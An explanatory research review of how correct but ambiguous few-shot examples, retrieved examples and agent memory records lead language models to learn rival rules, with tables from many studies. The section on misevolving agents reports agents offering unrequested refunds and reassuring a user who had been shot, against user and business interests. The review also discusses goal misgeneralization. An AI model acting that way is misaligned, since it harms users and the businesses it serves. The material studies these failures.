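
Larger models may therefore rely less on copying a similar example and more on forming a representation of the task. This could help a model find the intended rule, but it could also make its mistakes more consistent, because a representation of the wrong task would affect every query. Yin and Steinhardt used tasks with clear rules, so their results don't show which effect is more likely.

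Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested correct examples that fit more than one rule. For instance, if the task is to capitalise words, "Paris → Paris" also fits the rule "copy the word", while "dog → Dog" doesn't. Their prompts contained two ambiguous examples for every clear one.

In Google's gemma-2-2b, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear examples, whereas with ordinary prompts they had mostly favoured later ones. The heads still favoured clear examples when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples, and the effect was stronger when they allowed it. Information from the other examples evidently helped the model identify the informative ones.

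Wang and colleagues also found that the representation of the task was close to a weighted sum of the representations from the individual examples. This suggests another reason a single counterexample may not help much. In the Bayesian calculation, one clear example can outweigh ten ambiguous ones because evidence multiplies, but in a sum with equal weights, one example out of 21 contributes less than 5%. To outweigh the other twenty, it would need more than twenty times the weight of each.

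Paying more attention to clear examples can't help in Hindsight Neglect, because all ten demonstrations in the prompt are ambiguous. Researchers could extract the task representation from such a prompt, add it to queries where the two rules give different answers, and see which rule the model follows. Repeating this with several sizes of model from one family would show whether larger models represent a different rule or just apply the same one more consistently.

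## Can correct examples do harm when no second rule fits them?

The film-and-restaurant prompt is misleading because a second rule, sorting by topic, fits every example in it. Several studies have found that correct examples can also lower accuracy when nobody deliberately included a second rule and none is obvious. Some of these cases turn out to contain one, while others seem to have different causes, such as copying or the length of the prompt.

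### Correct and useful examples

Qiu and colleagues define an example's correctness and its usefulness separately. If g is the intended rule and D is the set of examples in the prompt, then for example i:

- **Correctness:** yᵢ = g(xᵢ)
- **Utility:** R(D without i) − R(D)

R is the model's error rate on a particular set of queries. If R is 6% without a certain example and 10% with it, the example's utility is −4 percentage points, even if its label is right.

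A proofreader can check the correctness of each example separately, but an example's usefulness also depends on the model, the other examples and the queries. A correct example that helps with one set of queries can therefore do harm with another.

To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues altered examples while keeping their answers right, and left the queries as they were:

- **Film reviews:** They reversed a review's meaning, usually by adding a negation, and updated the label.
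- **Logic problems:** They added distracting facts and shuffled the order of the facts. The reasoning and answer stayed the same.
- **Maths problems:** They added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there were.

### Negated reviews

The review experiment used 32 examples in each prompt. The researchers altered between none and all of them, chose which ones at random, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. An instruction to classify sentiment accompanied every example and query. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews for four of the five model families:

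| Model | No examples | None altered | Half altered | Three-quarters altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 97.3% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
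| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Smaller models generally lost more, which is the opposite of inverse scaling, though the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost less than the 70-billion one. The largest recent models barely changed, but they could already classify almost every review without examples.

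Disrupting the prompt doesn't fully explain the damage to the two Llama models that lost most. Qiu and colleagues tested this by replacing the reviews with neutral facts. With every review replaced, the smallest Llama 2 model still scored 85.6% and the smaller Llama 3.1 model 95.1%. But for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing half of the examples with neutral facts (91.7%) did more harm than replacing half with negated reviews (96.9%).

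### A rival rule in the ordinary examples

The researchers also tested the same prompts on altered reviews. This reveals a rival rule that the first test hides. A model could classify reviews in three ways:

- Going by the real sentiment gives the right answer on both kinds of review.
- Going by the emotive word, such as "wonderful", and ignoring the negation is right only on ordinary reviews.
- Reversing the emotive word is right only on altered reviews.

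If every answer followed one of these rules, we could calculate from the two scores how often the model used each. The share of answers based on the word would be 100% minus the score on altered reviews, the share based on reversing the word would be 100% minus the score on ordinary reviews, and the rest would be based on sentiment.

| Model | Examples | Ordinary reviews | Altered reviews | By sentiment | By word | By reversal |
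|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Ordinary | 100.0% | 48.0% | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Altered | 56.9% | 88.7% | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Ordinary | 100.0% | 37.3% | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Altered | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Ordinary | 100.0% | 39.2% | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | Altered | 92.1% | 15.8% | 8% | 84% | 8% |

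The last three columns are rough, because models also guess and may favour one label, and some alterations may not be simple negations. Still, they suggest that the unaltered prompt was misleading too. Ordinary reviews fit the rule "go by the emotive word" as well as they fit the rule "go by the sentiment". The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 79.1% of the altered reviews right without examples, but only 37.3% with 32 ordinary examples.

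The small Llama 2 model seems to have learned from the altered examples to often give the opposite of the answer the emotive word suggested. The small Qwen3.5 model kept answering according to the emotive word, even though the altered examples contradicted that rule.

Size didn't predict which models the ordinary examples misled. On altered reviews, Qwen2.5 scored 90.8% at 7 billion parameters, 37.3% at 32 billion and 80.2% at 72 billion. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models scored 99.9% and 96.7%.

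A rule can do harm without fitting every example. When 24 of the 32 examples were altered, the other eight contradicted the reversal rule, but the small Llama 2 model still lost about 20 points. Qiu and colleagues explain this by treating the prompt as a weighted mixture of ordinary and altered examples. If each altered example counts twice as much as an ordinary one, the altered examples' effective share is 48/56, or 86%, instead of 75%.

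They didn't measure these weights directly, but the position of the altered examples did affect the scores. With 28 altered examples, the small Llama 2 model scored 58.1% when they came last and 72.9% when their positions were random. By contrast, the smaller Llama 3.1 model, with 24 altered examples, scored 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last.

### Distracting facts and numbers

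The logic and maths experiments are better tests of whether correct examples can do harm without a rival rule, because the altered examples kept their original solutions. On easy logic problems, altering all eight examples in the prompt changed no model's accuracy, averaged over five runs, by more than 1.3 points.

With altered examples, the smaller Llama 3.1 model's score on hard problems fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, and the larger one's fell from 75.0% to 69.7%. These are drops of 5.9 and 5.3 points, but the paper reports them as relative drops of 10.2% and 7.1%, which makes the difference between the models look larger. Qwen2.5 fell by 6.9 points at 14 billion parameters and 3.7 at 72 billion. The larger Llama model still did much better with altered examples than with no examples, where it scored 58.3%.

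For maths, Qiu and colleagues tested only Llama 2, with 16 examples and ten runs:

| Parameters | Simple problems, none altered | Simple, all altered | Complex problems, none altered | Complex, all altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 79.0% | 69.6% | 50.5% | 28.2% |
| 13 billion | 77.4% | 78.9% | 55.9% | 56.1% |
| 70 billion | 73.5% | 67.1% | 53.4% | 55.9% |

The smallest model lost the most accuracy, but the largest also did worse on simple problems. Even here, a second rule could fit the examples. Every altered example leaves some numbers out of the calculation, and a model that learned to leave numbers out would fail on an ordinary problem where every number matters. Checking whether the wrong answers omit a needed number would test this, but the paper reports only accuracy.

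### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Examples can also hurt models that reason well on their own. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on AIME 2025, a school maths competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they automatically picked similar problems and gave the models DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to them as examples.

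| Test | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | About 6–16% | Up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1–5% | 4–8% |

Every model did worse with examples than without, and the drop grew as the researchers added more examples. Even a 32-billion-parameter model that had trained on R1's solutions did worse, although their style should have been familiar.

Wang and colleagues propose two causes. A model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to adapt a useful method. In one query, people had to sit in a row of chairs so that nobody had neighbours on both sides. The example listed forbidden pairs of adjacent items, and the model wrongly concluded that no two people could sit next to each other.

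Their main illustration of copying is less convincing. The query is about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The model reused an idea from the example and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. That is true if the number uses each digit once, so any mistake must lie elsewhere in the solution. The two sums total 36, so their difference is even. Because the number is divisible by 11, the difference is also a multiple of 11. The largest possible difference is 26 − 10 = 16, so it must be 0.

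A better test of copying let the model reason with the example in view, then removed the example before the model answered. Removing the example improved accuracy, but the model still scored lower than it did with no examples. This suggests that examples can interfere with both the reasoning and the final answer.

The proposed remedy, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the two problems, write down which methods might carry over, and solve the query without seeing the worked solution. A longer version also has the model check and revise its reasoning. These are the AIME scores:

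| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Most common of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

In the last column, the model sees no examples. It attempts each problem 32 times, and its most common answer counts. This method did slightly better on AIME, so much of the remedy's gain may come from extra computation. On GPQA, the version with revision beat this method for two of the three models.

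Prompt length is another possible cause of the original drop. The worked solutions for AIME averaged about 6,900 tokens including their answers, so three took up nearly 21,000. The maximum context was 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both prompt and output, as such limits usually do, the models had only about 11,000 tokens left for reasoning.

### When one picture is enough

Length can't easily explain a failure that begins with the first example. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested 11 open models that handle images and text, with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. One task was to sort small photographs into four categories.

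Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was 94% without examples and 43% after one correctly labelled example. It rose to 61% with two examples, then fell to 38% by 64 examples. Averaged over three tasks, the first example caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in this model and two others.

With one example in the prompt, 83% of Qwen2-VL-2B's answers repeated that example's label. This copying accounts for nearly all the errors. The label should be right for about 25% of queries, which leaves 58% where copying gives a wrong answer. Even if the model got every other query right, it would score 42%, almost exactly the score Rostami found.

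Copying the latest label explains less when the prompt contains more examples. The share of answers matching that label fell to around 35–42%, but more than half of the answers were still wrong at 16 examples.

Rostami used two further tests to check whether the models were learning a rule:

- **Shuffled labels:** Mixing up the labels in the examples made little difference to Qwen2-VL-2B, so it was mostly ignoring which label went with which picture.
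- **Arbitrary labels:** Replacing the category names with meaningless words forced the models to learn from the examples. Qwen2-VL-2B stayed near chance, while the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 32% to 80% with 16 examples.

These results are evidence against a rival rule about the pictures, because a model that had learned such a rule should have been sensitive to the labels. The rule "always give this label" fits a single example, but not a set of examples with two different labels.

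The accuracy of some other models fell gradually as they stopped producing valid labels, which looks more like trouble with long prompts.

Model size didn't predict the failure across families. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 84% to 24%, while the 2-billion-parameter SmolVLM fell only from 80% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 88% to 12% with four examples, then partly recovered. That result comes from one run of at most 40 queries. Rostami notes that these commercial models tend to give long answers, and used a stricter one-word prompt only for the arbitrary labels. Some of the drop could therefore come from answers the scoring program couldn't read.

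Rostami helped locate the problem by training small add-ons to Qwen2-VL-2B. On a task with simple shapes and arbitrary labels, an add-on placed where image information enters the language model raised accuracy from 39% to 91%. A similar add-on in the last third of the layers lowered it to 8%. The failure therefore seems to begin where the model combines the pictures with their labels, before it chooses an answer.

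### Reasoning that comes between the examples and the answer

A model's own reasoning can keep it from using correct examples well. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine sets of problems that required finding a pattern from examples. Immediate answers scored 5.1 points higher on average than answers given after reasoning, a relative advantage of 20.4%. On two datasets where the researchers varied the number of examples from 3 to 15, the gap widened as they added more.

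One possible reason is that reasoning puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Placing the model's reasoning before the examples improved accuracy, but models still did better when they answered immediately.

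On two datasets, irrelevant recitation did less harm than real reasoning, so distance isn't the whole explanation. The models were also often bad at stating the pattern. On one artificial language task, they found the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet got 16.7% of answers right when they reasoned first. They must sometimes have reached the right answer despite stating a wrong rule.

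The study didn't check whether those wrong rules fitted the examples, so some might have been rival rules and others mistakes. Reasoning first tended to reduce smaller models' performance more, and larger ones sometimes did equally well with or without it. Reasoning models from that period did no better overall. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three datasets, against 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 answering immediately.

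### Length and format

The evidence on prompt length is mixed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded questions with irrelevant text. At 30,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model could still copy 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers hid the padding from the model but kept the distance it created.

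Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, questions whether hidden padding is a fair test of length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a code in up to 32,000 tokens of text. At the full length, it scored 96–99% with neutral padding but 48–54% when Liu hid the same padding. Accuracy fell to 11–21% when the text contained statements that resembled the one the model needed, some of which gave a different code for the same item.

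If this applies to few-shot prompts, a similar example with a different answer could do more harm than thousands of neutral words. But finding a code requires little reasoning, and some kinds of padding can hurt on other tasks. On general-knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used another method to test whether the length or the content of examples lowers accuracy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model scored 58.3% on news topics without examples and 55.9% with them. It scored 59.3% when the examples stayed in the prompt but its final step was blocked from attending to them. This suggests that the drop came from the examples' content rather than their length, but the model got only five fewer questions right out of 204 with examples than without them, and seven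 fewer than with them blocked. Most of the other models gained a lot from the same kind of examples.

Examples also show a model how long its answer should be. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, three examples made models worse at maths and science. The examples gave only answers, and the paper suggests that models may have copied this format and skipped their usual reasoning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) used no examples on harder problems for a similar reason.

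Recent models can still benefit from examples when the prompt is their main source of information. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra, given 32 examples, exceeded 80% accuracy on a task that involved tracking positions in a network, even without written reasoning.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each possible cause predicts a different response to a change in the prompt:

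| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival rule | Use queries on which the rules disagree, then add an example that contradicts the rival | Errors match the rival rule and become less common after the new example |
| A different kind of input | Alter the queries in the same way as the examples | The harm disappears |
| Copying | Change the answer in the latest or most similar example | The model's answer changes with it |
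| Prompt length | Replace the examples with visible neutral text of the same length | Accuracy falls just as much |
| Answer format | Keep the problems but vary how much reasoning the examples show | The model's reasoning changes in length, and its accuracy changes too |

One test is often not enough to tell what a model has learned. In the review experiment, altering the queries helped the small Llama 2 model, which could mean that it had learned to read negation or that it had only learned to reverse emotive words. Either would give the right answer on "I can't say this film is wonderful", but only the first would do so on "I can't deny this film is wonderful", which contains a negation but is positive. Adding reviews like the second would show which the model had learned.

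## Where does this happen in practical use?

People wrote or selected most of the prompts described so far to see whether a model would fail, so the failure might not matter in practical use. The Inverse Scaling Prize gave no top award partly because nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated that the failures could have serious real-world consequences, though McKenzie and colleagues thought they could.

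Misleading prompts can also arise by chance. Suppose someone drew ten bets at random for a prompt like the one in Hindsight Neglect, and each had an 80% chance of turning out as its expected value suggested. All ten would follow the misleading pattern about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With only four bets, all would follow it 41% of the time.

To find out whether such accidents do harm, we need cases where nobody chose the examples to mislead. We are most likely to find these cases in systems where software picks the examples, or where an AI system saves and reuses records of its own work.

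### A needless question

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as j + o − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns. The computer asked for their values one at a time and then gave the answer.

The researchers then tested Gopher on new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number of unknowns. Gopher behaved correctly with one or three unknowns, but it still responded with a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

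At least three rules fit the ten dialogues. They differ in how many questions the model should ask:

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each unknown (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about each unknown, but always ask something | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matches the last rule. The prompt also began with an instruction that mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and told the computer to ask for the unknown ones, but the examples apparently had more influence.

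Shah and colleagues designed this case to produce the failure, but someone could easily make the same mistake by accident. A person who wants to show a model how to ask for missing information will naturally pick examples where information is missing. The harm here was one wasted question, and the researchers tested only one size of model.

### The same mistake in training

Shah and colleagues treat Gopher's question as a case of goal misgeneralization. This happens when a system could do the intended task but competently pursues a different goal, despite receiving only correct feedback. Two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data but behave differently on new data, just as two rules can fit the same demonstrations.

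They illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. The user, Alice, loses 1 point for each unit of price, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant looks for weights that explain her choices and settles on +1, −5 and +2, which means that it thinks she likes expensive night flights. The first three flights below come from the paper, and the last two are invented:

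| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice: A (booked) | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: D | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: E | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Flight A ranks first under both sets of weights because it is the only nonstop flight. In the new choice, Alice would pick flight D, but the assistant would book flight E.

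Correct but misleading examples have arisen unintentionally in medical research. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another program, for chest X-rays, was more likely to predict pneumonia if the image came from a hospital with sicker patients.

The comparison with prompts is limited because a wrong rule learned from a prompt no longer affects the model once the prompt is removed, while a wrong goal learned in training stays in the weights and affects every later use. An accidental pattern also has to hold across far more examples in training than in a prompt with ten demonstrations.

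A model can learn a wrong rule even if the rule doesn't fit all of its training examples. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a simple game earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned no points. The researchers trained the agent on short games, in which monsters were nearly always around. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The training games contained enough information to show that shields were useful only for protection, but an agent that always collected them still scored well.

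Unlike the game-playing agent, a language model also brings preferences from earlier training to a prompt and can read instructions, so results about size in one setting may not hold in the other. Shah and colleagues suggest that greater scale often makes systems more robust, but they leave its effect on goal misgeneralization to future work.

### Examples chosen by software

Many systems store solved problems and, for each new problem, add the most similar ones to the prompt. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such retrieved examples with random ones. The random examples were the model's own successful solutions, while the retrieved ones came from problems that the model had solved on only some attempts.

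| Model and test | No examples | Three random | Three retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, maths | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Gemma 4, maths | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3, finding a name in a list | 31.3% | 46.1% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 4, following instructions | 39.8% | 34.6% | 37.4% |

Only Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, did much worse with retrieved examples. In the other three rows, the two kinds of example gave similar results.

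Zhang and colleagues attribute much of Ministral's drop to prompt length. Difficult problems tend to have long solutions, so the prompts with retrieved examples averaged 11,112 tokens, compared with 3,859 for those with random examples. When they used one retrieved example instead of three, the prompt shrank to 3,807 tokens and accuracy returned to 68.5%, closing the whole gap of about 42 points.

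However, this change also removed two solved problems that the model could confuse with the real one. With three retrieved examples, 64.3% of Ministral's responses wrongly gave the answer to one of the examples, compared with 14.9% with one retrieved example. Since 73.5% of responses in the three-example test were wrong, this confusion could account for almost nine-tenths of the errors. Ministral often seems to have answered the wrong question, which is a different failure from applying the wrong rule to the right question.

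Prompt length also doesn't explain why the shorter prompts hurt performance. Ministral scored 87.5% without examples and about 19 points lower with just three random ones.

To test length separately, Zhang and colleagues paraphrased each test problem so that it was still solved the same way, then used the solved paraphrase as an example. One copy improved accuracy a great deal. More copies helped at first, but eventually accuracy fell below the score without examples. Since every copy was relevant, they conclude that length alone can lower accuracy this much. But each copy also added a solved problem with a different answer from the query's, so neutral filler would have isolated the effect of length better.

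### Agents that reuse their own records

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running code or using a website. Many agents save records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. Most studies of these agents measure only how often they succeed, which can't show what rule an agent inferred from its records.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled one stored in an agent's memory, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this the experience-following property.

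They tested three agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with several ways of managing the records. The strictest method compared each output with the known answer and saved it only if it was right (or, for driving, close enough). They then added a rule that deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it often enough and its average score on those tasks was low.

| Agent's task | Starting records only | Save everything | Save only correct outputs | Also delete records with poor results |
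|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about hospital records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Planning a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Identifying network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

Saving everything hurt the agents mainly because they copied earlier mistakes. The last column is more relevant to correct examples. Every record added during the test had passed the strict check, yet deleting some still raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Deleting rarely used records instead made almost no difference to two agents and slightly hurt the third, so a smaller store doesn't explain the gain.

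This is still weak evidence that the deleted records misled the agent. A record could get a poor score just because the agent kept retrieving it for difficult tasks. The agent's outputs didn't resemble these records even when the tasks were similar, so Xiong and colleagues suspect that the records gave little guidance, which would make them unhelpful rather than misleading.

### Records that no longer apply

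A record that was correct when an agent saved it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, using 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. For each task, they gave the agent ten records of earlier successes, written for an older version of the simulator's commands.

| Records in the prompt | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Qwen2.5, 72 billion |
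|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Records cut to about an eighth of the length | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records with updated commands | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The outdated commands caused nearly all of the smaller model's loss. Shortening the records recovered only 3 of the 52 points the model had lost, while updating 19 of the 877 lines recovered all 52 and more. The larger model recovered 11 of its 18 lost points from shortening alone, though shortening also removed some of the outdated commands.

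An outdated command is more like a wrong example than an ambiguous one, because it no longer works. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a study of agents playing puzzle games, describes a case closer to the problem of two rules. In one game, the action that brings two markers together in one level has the reverse effect in the next. In all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the new level.

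The agent's log of the earlier level was equally consistent with the action always bringing the markers together and with the direction depending on the level, so nobody could have found the mistake from that log. The fix that worked was to require the agent to set the direction each time it ran its program.

*STRATA* (2026) describes a more serious mistake in a simulated science laboratory. An agent retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar to the new one but had the opposite goal, and it copied the steps exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without records solved the task. Linking procedures to their opposites, so that the agent also saw a warning and the right procedure, raised the overall laboratory score from 78.7 to 89.8. When an automatic rule created the links, the score rose to 96.7.

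Agents make similar mistakes. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents applied habits that had worked before to tasks with different requirements. In *MemTransfer* (2026), agents in a simulated warehouse were less successful when relevant records were replaced with histories of other tasks. Neither result shows that a particular rival rule caused the failures.

### Learning what earns approval

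Sometimes the accidental pattern links an action to good feedback. Suppose a customer-service agent's records show that refunds earned high ratings. The records fit both "refund customers who are owed money" and "offer refunds, because customers like them". Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that agents with such records sometimes offered refunds nobody had asked for.

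Researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained past actions with their feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had worked before but went against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

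The consequences would be serious in real use, but the researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the objection to contrived prompts applies here too. However, they report similar results from simulations where the agent built up its own history.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) comes closest to isolating a rival rule in agents' records. Its researchers searched the records for features that predicted an action without causing it. For example, when a task involves heating something, an agent retrieves records that mention a microwave and also needs to go to the microwave. It may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a record mentions one.

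A memory system called A-Mem raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on ordinary household tasks from 51.9% to 76.3%, but it also made the model reason from accidental patterns more often. On queries designed to trigger those patterns, the rate of such reasoning rose from 10.6% to 39.5% when the records included the pattern's underlying cause, and from 7.3% to 61.8% when they didn't. Because of how the queries were designed, these rates don't measure how often the model would take such shortcuts in normal use.

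### Comparisons of model size

Few studies of agent memory compare sizes of the same model, and their results conflict. On the household tasks with outdated commands, performance fell much less for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the 14-billion-parameter one. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) found larger losses in larger models, but they used deliberately wrong advice.

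They gave agents plausible but wrong notes about tasks on websites. The table shows how often each agent followed the note at its first step, and its success rate on the tasks where it did so:

| Model | Followed the note | Success without the note | Success with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
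| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The larger models followed the notes about as often as the smaller ones. Their scores fell further because they started higher, and they still did better than the smaller models in the same family. Each row is based on only 42 to 53 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two Qwen models' losses overlap (−4 to 23 points for the smaller and 12 to 39 for the larger).
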